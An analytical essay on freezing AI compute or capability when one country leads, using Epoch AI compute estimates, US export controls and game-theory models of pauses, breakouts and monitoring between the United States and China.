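# Freezing AI Capability or Compute When One Side Is Already Ahead

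## What a freeze fixes, and how far ahead the leader is

In a freeze agreement, two or more parties agree to hold a stated quantity at or near its level on a given date. In artificial intelligence (AI), the quantity is usually capability (what the best systems can do) or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run those systems). People who propose a freeze mostly want time to test systems before stronger ones arrive or to write rules for them. A freeze meant to be temporary is usually called a pause.

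A freeze can also hold in place whatever lead one party has on the starting date. The party ahead in the frozen quantity is the leader and the other is the follower. In AI, the main pair is the United States and China. The size of the lead has become part of the argument over whether to slow down at all. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and asks how far ahead is far enough. Nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer.

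### Freezes, ceilings and ratios

Several other kinds of limit resemble a freeze. A ban forbids an activity, whatever level anyone has reached. A reduction makes the parties give up something they already have. An equal ceiling sets the same limit for everyone, so a follower below it can keep growing until it reaches that limit. A ratio limit gives the parties different ceilings in a fixed proportion, and those ceilings can stay the same or rise together. A freeze in place is technically a ratio limit whose ratio is set by what the parties held on the starting date and whose ceilings never rise.

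Which of these a freeze turns out to be depends a good deal on what it covers. The simplest freeze covers the installed stock of chips, with each party keeping what it has and replacing what breaks. Someone still has to choose a unit for measuring that stock. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing performance. A freeze on the number of chips would leave China free to swap weak ones for strong ones. Analysts therefore tend to count in H100-equivalents, converting each chip into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance.

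Even that leaves open what "performance" means. A Russian account of Epoch's work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), compares all the AI chips sold up to mid-2025 with all those sold up to mid-2026. Their peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6 times. Their estimated capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, rose 4.6 times, because that work also depends on memory and on the links between chips. The second figure is a calculated potential, and in a check with one real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached only about half the throughput Epoch had calculated. Still, a treaty that froze only the arithmetic rate would leave a lot of room for the hardware to become more capable.

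A looser version of the freeze lets each party keep buying chips at this year's rate but no faster, so its stock grows linearly instead of exponentially.

Limits on training runs use another unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of FLOPs. A cap on run size leaves data centres free for other work, including experiments and serving customers. If the parties set a single cap at the size of the largest run so far, the cap is an equal ceiling, because the follower can still train larger runs until it reaches the cap.

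The same goes for capability. A rule that nobody may train a system better than today's best sets the same limit for both sides, and the follower may catch up to the leader within it. The lead is locked in only if each party must stay at its own present level, which is a much harsher term for the follower. Freezing compute does not settle whether the lead lasts, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute produces, rises as methods improve.

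### Ten units against three

Suppose the leader holds 10 units of compute and the follower 3. Without an agreement, assume the leader's stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the rate Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives for world capacity in the year to mid-2026. (The rate depends on the period chosen. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.) After two years the leader has 67.6 units. The table uses three invented growth rates for the follower. Each cell gives the leader's units, then the follower's, then the ratio between them. In the last row, the agreement lets both ceilings rise by half each year.

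| After two years | Follower's own growth 1.5× a year | 2.6× a year | 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 67.6 and 6.8 (10 to 1) | 67.6 and 20.3 (3.3 to 1) | 67.6 and 48 (1.4 to 1) |
| Freeze in place | 10 and 3 (3.3 to 1) | 10 and 3 (3.3 to 1) | 10 and 3 (3.3 to 1) |
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 10 and 6.8 (1.5 to 1) | 10 and 10 (1 to 1) | 10 and 10 (1 to 1) |
| 10:3 ratio with growth | 22.5 and 6.8 (3.3 to 1) | 22.5 and 6.8 (3.3 to 1) | 22.5 and 6.8 (3.3 to 1) |

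The ratio between the two sides' compute probably matters more than the difference in units. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. If so, states with 10 and 3 units of compute are about as far apart in capability as states with 67.6 and 20.3, other things equal.

On that reading, who gains from a freeze in place depends on how fast each side would have grown without it. If both would have grown at the same rate, the freeze leaves their relative positions unchanged, though both end up with far less compute than they would have had. If the follower would have grown fourfold a year, it would have cut the leader's advantage to 1.4 to 1, so the freeze helps the leader. If the follower would have grown only 50% a year, the leader's advantage would have widened to 10 to 1, so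 the freeze helps the follower.

The equal ceiling helps the follower at all of these rates. If the follower grows 2.6 times a year, it catches up after about 15 months; at the slowest rate, it needs almost three years. The ratio limit leaves the two sides in the same ratio as the freeze, but with more compute each. The slow follower has 6.8 units with or without the limit, while the leader has 22.5 instead of 67.6. Freezing growth gives almost the same result. If both stocks grew 2.6 times last year and yearly purchases then stay flat, the leader reaches 22.3 units and the follower 6.7.

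### Where the follower expected to be

So a follower can learn little about how much it would lose from a freeze by looking at the gap on the starting date. It has to compare the frozen position with the one it expected to reach, and it loses the most if it expected to catch up. Catching up would be hard. To do so within two years in the example, the follower would have to grow by a factor of about 4.7 a year, compared with the leader's 2.6.

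China does not look to be on such a path in chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* records its October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips it makes itself. 何 puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter and a weak source, cites the same research for yearly American shares of 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024 and 72% in 2025.

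Other counts give quite different ratios:

- By ownership, Epoch AI put Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips. Those are not a rounding error. Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
- By what the top developers can use, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gets about 16 to 1 in America's favour, a figure that ChinaTalk relays.
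- By data-centre power, the United States has 56 gigawatts and China 24, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). China has about 50 more under construction or announced.

Choosing which quantity to freeze therefore also means choosing the ratio. Freezing power would fix it at about 2.3 to 1, and freezing chip performance at about 7 to 1.

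Power is also where the case for a Chinese catch-up is strongest. Világgazdaság reports that builders in the Inner Mongolian hub of Ulanqab finish a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe an electricity build-out that could help China narrow the gap. But data centres also need chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI projects that the memory shortage will ease, with Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory shrinking from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, however, it projects that Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of that memory will grow from almost threefold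 to ninefold.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, about 7% of the largest American one, and projects 141,000 for early 2028. Growth at this one site is close to the 1.5-times column of the table. Forecasters who expect China to gain ground expect only a small gain. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of world AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from 11% to around 15% by 2031.

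On this evidence, a freeze on compute would hurt China less than the phrase "locking in the American lead" suggests, and might improve its relative position. But Beijing may not share this forecast. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes China's new five-year plan, which calls for faster self-reliance in strategic technologies. If Beijing believes the plan will work, it will judge a freeze against the progress it expects from the plan.

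### Freezing one side by export control

China's path depends heavily on American policy. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the original policy "freeze-in-place" and contrasts it with a "sliding scale", which allows exports of better chips as Huawei's chips improve.

The name is a little misleading, because only one party stands still. Rhodium describes the aim as the widest possible lead, which in the example is the top-left cell, 67.6 against 6.8, far from 10 against 3. An agreed freeze would stop the leader too and would have the follower's consent. An imposed one gives the follower a strong reason to get round it and doesn't restrain the leader in return. The smuggling estimates are one sign of this. Another is the tax relief and cheaper electricity that, according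 to Világgazdaság, Beijing offers data centres that use Chinese chips. Rhodium thinks the controls greatly accelerated the self-reliance drive.

A government that imposes a freeze can also loosen or tighten it later. The Trump administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 and capped shipments to China at 50% of American sales, according to Esposito and Sergi. The cap is in effect a ratio limit written by one side. The Institute for Progress (2026) calculated that the rule could allow up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. A change of that size would move China into a different column of the table, but Beijing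 has reportedly said it will approve purchases only in exceptional cases. More recently, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting Asian data-centre capacity to Chinese customers, according to a late November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, calls the existing ones incredibly successful. Esposito and Sergi argue that the hope of freezing a capability gap with export restrictions has repeatedly proved optimistic. Both can be right, because the American share of new compute has grown while the best American and Chinese models are still months apart.

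### Months behind

The capability gap is the distance between the two parties' best systems on some measure of what they can do. Its most common form is the raw lead, the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure of six and a half months for late 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, losing rented chips and access to American models' outputs could widen the gap to nine months.

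Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. Many Chinese models are open-weight, but this figure compares open and closed models rather than countries, and it covers a shorter period, so it does not show that China has caught up by three months.

Some estimates measure the gap in performance rather than months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware gave scores of 65 for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, which had recently changed its method. Converting a difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise, and the tests measure different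 things.

The estimates in months also share a weakness. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead.

For a freeze with a single capability ceiling, catch-up time is a more useful measure than the raw lead. It is the number of months the follower would need to reach a leader that has stopped, and it may well be longer than the raw lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Once the leader stops, followers get no new, stronger models to distil. Distillation may already be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new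 defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the raw lead could grow towards 13 months even without an agreement, and a follower offered a freeze at its present level would do better to accept early.

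## Game theory on whether both sides would agree

A follower that expects to fall further behind has a reason to accept a freeze early, but governments also consider factors other than compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers deciding whether to pause advanced AI. Each government in the model cares about its share of control over what comes next, the risk of catastrophe, and the cost of racing.

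Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the value of cooperating as C and the value of racing as R:

C = (1 − p0)(Y + sZ) − d

R = (1 − p2)(Y + sZ) − c

Y is the value a country gets from surviving, apart from any control it has. Z is the extra value of complete control, and s is the share of control the country expects. The chance of catastrophe is p0 if both countries pause and p2 if both race. A country loses d by pausing or c by racing, whether or not a catastrophe happens. A catastrophe also wipes out Y and Z.

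In Gan's example, Y is 1, Z is 4, and each country has half the control. Cooperation has a 10% risk and a cost of 0.2, while racing has a 40% risk and a cost of 0.8. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and racing is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Each country therefore gains 1.5 by cooperating, with 0.9 from the lower risk and 0.6 from the lower cost. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so the example illustrates a trade-off and is not a forecast.

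### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Both countries can prefer an agreement to a race and still end up racing. Gan assumes that if one country pauses and the other carries on, the one that carries on takes all the control, at a 20% risk of catastrophe. The country that carries on gets a payoff of 3.2, and the one that paused gets 0.6. Each cell below gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

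| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.6 and 3.2 |
| Leader races | 3.2 and 0.6 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The leader does better by racing whether the follower pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). The follower faces the same choice, so both race and get 1.0 each. Talking won't help, because each would break its word even if it were certain that the other would keep it. For both to pause, something has to make cheating less attractive.

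A fairly small increase in the risk of a one-sided race changes the game. If that risk is 35% instead of 20%, the lone racer's payoff falls to 2.45, just below the 2.5 from pausing together. Each country now prefers to pause if the other pauses, and to race if the other races. This is a trust game in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. To pause together, each country needs good reason to believe the other will pause too.

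A leader and a follower may also care about relative gains, meaning how much each has compared with its rival. Shares of control are one example, since one country's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. If only control mattered, and racing added no risk or expense, any freeze that improved one country's position would worsen the other's, and the loser would refuse. An agreement is possible because a catastrophe would hurt both countries, and so does the expense of racing.

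### Promises from a rising power

A binding promise would solve the problem in either game. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why promises between states lose their value when the balance of power is shifting. War always destroys something, so some peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. To rule out misjudgement as the cause of war, Powell asks why states that know each other's strength perfectly would still fight.

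Suppose two states divide a stream of benefits each year, and no higher authority can hold them to a future division. Either can attack to secure a permanent share, but doing so destroys part of the total. If one state is rising, it has to promise its rival a generous share later to keep the rival from attacking now. Once it is strong, it will want to break that promise. The declining state expects this, so it attacks while it still has the advantage. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

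Some shifts in power are small enough to bargain over. Powell finds that peace breaks down when the shift in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total benefit minus what the two states could secure in total by fighting. In the simplest case, the states care a great deal about the future and war destroys 20% of the total benefit. The declining state then attacks if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the rise is much smaller, the rising state can keep the peace by making concessions.

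Powell writes about war, but racing plays a similar part in AI. A leader that is pulling away can promise to share the benefits later, and a follower that is catching up can promise restraint once it draws level, but neither promise is binding. A freeze should help because it stops the shift in power, at least in the quantity it covers. But the freeze itself depends on a promise to keep it. A party that could gain enough from a breakout (a secret advance while the other side complies) has the same reason to break its word as Powell's rising state. If the freeze is temporary, both sides must also consider who will be better placed when it ends.

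*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the possibility that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that one state quickly gains a decisive advantage through superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Concessions can't make up for such a large and sudden shift. Even so, Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that it would lead to a preventive war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Officials who dismiss it also have little reason to want a freeze.

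Two sides can gain from a deal even over something they can't divide, as superintelligence would be if only one country could control it. Powell makes this point about territory. If one state would win a war over an indivisible province with a probability of 60%, both would do better to draw lots at those odds, because a draw destroys nothing. But the loser of the draw can still fight. In AI, too, a draw would be cheaper and safer than a race, but nobody could make the loser accept the result.

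Powell gives the trust game less weight as an explanation of war because both sides prefer the peaceful outcome, and theory does not explain well why they would settle on war instead.

### When inspections are themselves a threat

States seldom limit their arms, even though enough monitoring would let each side detect cheating at once, so that trust would hardly matter. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a conflict between two requirements for monitoring. It must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a large military advantage. For example, an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

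In this model, one state can arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. Opening up makes cheating easier to catch, but it can leave the state worse off if the deal collapses into conflict. The state will comply only if the benefits it would lose by cheating, multiplied by its chance of losing them, exceed what it could gain.

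Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period, and that success reveals it. If spies would detect an unfinished programme 10% of the time, the cheater's overall chance of losing the benefits of the deal is 19%. If inspectors would detect it 60% of the time, that chance is 64%, so inspections more than triple the expected penalty. But if inspections also expose too many weaknesses, the inspecting side may do better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Sometimes no level of openness is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to avoid this second problem, so no deal is possible even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

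Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three historical rivalries that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Only one side can arm in their basic model. In an online appendix, they let both sides arm and get the same main results.

In AI, the severity of the trade-off would depend on what inspectors have to check. Counting the chips in a data centre might reveal little beyond its size and location. Checking what the chips are computing brings inspectors much closer to training methods, models and cyber defences. The leader probably has more research secrets to lose, since a follower could use them to catch up. The follower may worry more that inspections will show a stronger rival what to attack or where to tighten export controls. Rendall and colleagues treat states' willingness to accept the monitoring an agreement needs as a key open question. Gan's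 model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not these security risks, so it probably overestimates how much monitoring the two sides would accept.

### Four worlds at a 15% risk

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often argue that racing is in each state's interest whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a model to test this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

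Two states, one of them ahead, each choose once between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its victory is safe, but it moves more slowly. The outcome depends on four variables:

- The capability gap combines compute, research progress and economic size into a single measure of the leader's advantage, which sets each state's chance of winning.
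- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is the harm from a catastrophe, in multiples of the benefit of a safe win. Both states pay it, whoever caused it.
- Uncertainty covers whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, and when. The more of it there is, the less the gap decides who wins.

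Roussel and colleagues find four possible worlds. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause because a catastrophe would be too harmful for racing to be worthwhile. In "Preemption", both race, even if they agree that the race will probably end badly. "Trust" is the trust game, where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely, while the follower races because skimping on safety is its best chance of winning.

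The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty (0.1 on their scale). The columns show the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Cost of uncontrolled AI | 50% (parity) | 73% | 88% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption | Subversion |
| 2 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion | Subversion |
| 3 | Trust | Trust | Subversion | Subversion |
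| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Near parity, states are strongly tempted to race because cutting corners changes their odds so much. A state with even odds raises its chance of winning to 82% if it races while its rival pauses. If a catastrophe is no worse than a safe win is good, the leader pauses only when it is nearly certain to win. At parity, both sides racing remains a stable outcome until a catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

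A wide gap makes it easier for the leader to pause and harder for the follower. At parity, each state will join a mutual pause once the harm from uncontrolled AI is about 1.6. With a very wide gap, the leader will pause however small the harm, but the follower will pause only once it reaches about 4.2. So if both governments put the harm at 3, rivals at parity might manage a mutual pause, while a follower with a 12% chance of winning would race against a leader that had stopped. If they put it at 5, a pause is easier with the wide gap, because both states would pause without having to trust each other.

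Lower stakes make agreement easier. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 4.2 to about 0.8 and 2.6. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect.

These thresholds are sensitive to the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, though median estimates of the chance of extinction are often around 5%. At 5%, the thresholds rise to about 2.9 and 6.9, so someone who thinks the risk is small has to think the catastrophe would be much worse before a pause makes sense.

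The model's definition of a pause matters even more for a freeze agreement. When both states pause in the model, development continues safely and one of them still wins, with the leader's odds unchanged. A distant follower gets almost nothing from that, which is a large part of why it races. In a real freeze, nobody wins while the freeze lasts, and the follower keeps its position.

In the cell with a cost of 3 and a leader at 88%, the follower gets 0.12 of a safe win from a mutual pause and 0.15 from racing alone. If a freeze left it with a position worth more than 0.15, it would have no reason to race while the leader complied. The leader would need a position worth at least 0.39. A freeze worth 0.54 of a safe win in total could satisfy both, if divided suitably. Subversion is a real danger, but it would be less likely than the model suggests under a freeze that left the follower something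 worth keeping.

In the model, both states also agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and know exactly how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain and additional players would make it harder. The modeled states also choose only once, whereas real governments could start with a pause and later change their minds.

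They end by arguing that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing expert statements, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the founding of AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence for the variable in the model, because a government can set up an institute and still think that losing to its rival would be worse. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's more recent "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he would put the winner's advantage close to 1.

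### How small a share the follower would accept

Gan's formulas describe a real freeze more closely, because a country that cooperates keeps a share of control. But Gan gives it the same share whether it cooperates or races, and a race might end with shares quite different from the frozen ones. The calculations below extend Gan's formulas by giving each country one share under the freeze and another in the race, so they are not Gan's results.

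With the same numbers as the example, racing is still worth 1.0 to a follower that expects half the control if it races. Cooperating with a frozen share f is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4f) − 0.2. The follower therefore does at least as well by accepting the freeze if its frozen share is at least one twelfth (about 0.083), well below the half it expects from racing.

If the follower instead believes that a race carries a 15% risk rather than 40%, and that racing costs no more than pausing, it needs a frozen share of at least 0.458, nearly everything it expected from the race. Either change alone would also raise the minimum from 0.083. Removing the cost saving from pausing would raise it to 0.25, and lowering the risk would raise it to 0.29.

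The earlier example of 10 units of compute against 3 shows how this works when the race would change the ratio. If each side's share of control equals its share of compute, a freeze gives the leader 0.77 of the control and the follower 0.23. Without a freeze, each side expects a share of control equal to the share of compute it would have after two years. The 15% columns again leave out any cost savings.

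| Follower's yearly growth without a freeze | Follower's minimum at 40% risk | Follower's minimum at 15% | Leader's minimum at 40% | Leader's minimum at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 2.6× (same as leader) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 4× | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

At a believed risk of 40%, both countries accept the freeze in every row. At 15%, they both accept only if they would have grown at the same rate. A fast-growing follower refuses because it wants at least 0.38 and would get 0.23. If the follower is growing slowly, it accepts, but the leader refuses because it wants 0.84 and would get 0.77. So when the believed risk is low, the party that expects to gain ground turns the freeze down. That party is the United States under the estimates in which China adds chips more slowly.

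The result depends less than one might expect on how much a government values control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggest that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind a rival, and compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." In the formulas, a government that thinks this way gets nothing from surviving without control, so Y is 0. Ignoring costs, its minimum share is its expected race share multiplied by (1 − p2)/(1 − p0). If it expects half the control from a race, it will accept a third at a 40% risk, but at a 15% risk it wants a 47% share. It holds out for more than other governments do, but will still agree to a deal if the risk is high enough.

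So a follower's tolerance of a locked-in lead depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the race is, and the two sides may disagree about that. Suppose the leader puts the risk at 40% and a fast-growing follower puts it at 15%. The leader would accept as little as 0.14 of the control and the follower wants at least 0.38, so many divisions of control would satisfy both. A freeze in place still fails because it gives the follower only 0.23. The leader would have to offer a ratio of roughly 1.6 to 1 instead of the present 3.3 to 1.

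Neither side can see what the other believes, though. Powell notes that bargainers with private information often have a reason to misrepresent it. A follower that is very afraid of losing control of AI might benefit from hiding that fear, since the calmer it appears, the more the leader has to offer.

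## Game theory on how long a freeze holds while compute grows

Two countries that both gain from a freeze when they sign it may not both want to keep it two years later. In Gan's example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause but 3.2 from a breakout that the other fails to answer. The agreement therefore holds only while each expects the other to notice a breakout and respond in time. Most of *Agreements Have a Clock* is about how long the other side has to respond, and why that time shrinks even when nobody cheats.

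The scenario begins when AI systems can automate the engineering side of machine learning. At full speed, the leader would then need 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the agreement, both countries stop making their systems more capable but keep adding chips, which they use to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. This is somewhat faster than the yearly factor of 2.6 to 3.3 in Epoch AI's figures, so events may unfold more slowly than in the scenario. Several other inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for slowing American AI development by law. They are unmeasured judgements in a worked example.

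### Catch-up time and the raw lead

The follower in Gan's model advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. It also learns from the leader, for instance by distilling the leader's models or copying its methods, and this diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops with a gap of G0, the follower moves quickly at first and then slows down, because there is less and less left to copy. The gap after t months is

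G(t) = (G0 + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG0/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. The raw lead depends on the same quantities. Before the halt, the follower was keeping pace at a speed of a + δG0, so it was G0/(a + δG0) months behind. Dividing one by the other gives

T*/raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

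For a follower that copies nothing, u is zero and the catch-up time equals the raw lead. If u is 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the raw lead. If capability is measured in months of the leader's earlier progress, a six-month lead is a gap of 6. Before the halt, the follower gains 1 a month, 0.8 of it by copying and 0.2 by its own research. Once the leader stops, the gap falls to 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine, and closes only after 12. By then the follower has only its own research to rely on and is moving at a fifth of its old speed.

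These numbers match AI Futures Project's estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan works backwards from those estimates to calculate how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If catching up takes 12 months, the share is 94% for a raw lead of four months, 80% for six months, and 58% for eight months. A fuller version of the model, in which compute grows and AI speeds up research, gives 81%. The one-year estimate therefore holds only if Chinese developers rely very heavily on American work. If they rely on it less, they would catch up sooner after a US halt.

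Policy can also change the follower's catch-up time. In the fuller version, halving diffusion lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Gan matches better security for algorithms to the first change and chip restrictions to the second, but does not estimate what either policy would cost or whether it would work.

A leader acting alone can't pause for longer than the catch-up time without being overtaken, but two countries acting together can. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers it to 7%, and one of 36 months to 2.3%. However, Gan assumes that whichever country finishes first then ends the danger from the other's programme. If the follower's programme carries on instead, the chance of catastrophe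 after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

### The response window and the price of monitoring

The response window is the time a complying party has to detect and answer a breakout before losing its position. When the follower cheats, Gan sets the window at the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. In the main example, the restart time is zero.

During the freeze the capability gap stays the same while compute grows, and after two years each side has 16 times as much. Gan assumes that research speeds up only with the square root of compute, so a secret programme launched after two years would do its own research four times as fast as one launched at the start. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. It falls by about half rather than three quarters because copying doesn't speed up. An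 inspection system that is fast enough in the first month can therefore be too slow later. If the follower breaks out in month 12 and inspectors take ten months to find out, they have met a one-year standard, but the follower has already overtaken the frozen leader.

Powell describes a shift in power that both states can see coming. Under a freeze, the visible gap stays the same while compute grows, so a government that watches only the gap would miss the shift.

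To deter a breakout, the other side has to be likely enough to catch it within the window. Let m be the rate at which monitoring turns up a secret programme, in findings per month. The chance of catching a breakout within a window of w months is then 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught gets the racing payoff of 1.0, and one that isn't gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

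This works out to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ. It measures how tempting a breakout is. The monitoring rate m has to be at least ξ/w, so halving the window w doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring also lowers a country's payoff. If each unit of m lowers it by η, neither country will accept more than (C − R)/η, because beyond that it would do better to race. Gan sets η at 27, so the most both will accept is 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The two limits meet when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

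| Month of the freeze | Follower's window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Cost of that monitoring to each country | Payoff left from cooperating | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

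The window passes the critical length at month 18.9. In month 24 the two countries could still deter each other, but the monitoring would reduce each country's payoff to 0.70, below the 1.0 it gets from racing. At a review on that date, both would rather let the agreement lapse than continue the monitoring.

Deterrence in this sense is quite weak, because at the start of the freeze it requires only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. The other 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. Even if the countries bought as much monitoring as both would pay for, a breakout at the start would still succeed 51% of the time, and I doubt many defence ministries would consider that verification. A government that wanted to keep a breakout's chance of success to 10% would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the limit.

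Catching a cheat also helps only if the other side then acts. A country that discovers a breakout can restart its own programme for a payoff of 1.0, or keep waiting for a payoff of 0.6. Restarting recovers its share of control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk, but the extra spending and danger subtract 0.8. The threat to restart is therefore believable here, though it would not be if the race were dangerous enough.

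### What moves the date

How long the agreement can hold depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, and the agreement can hold through month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost lengthens the critical window to 13.79 months, which is longer than the follower's window on the first day, so no agreement is possible. No evidence supports Gan's choice of 27 for the cost of monitoring.

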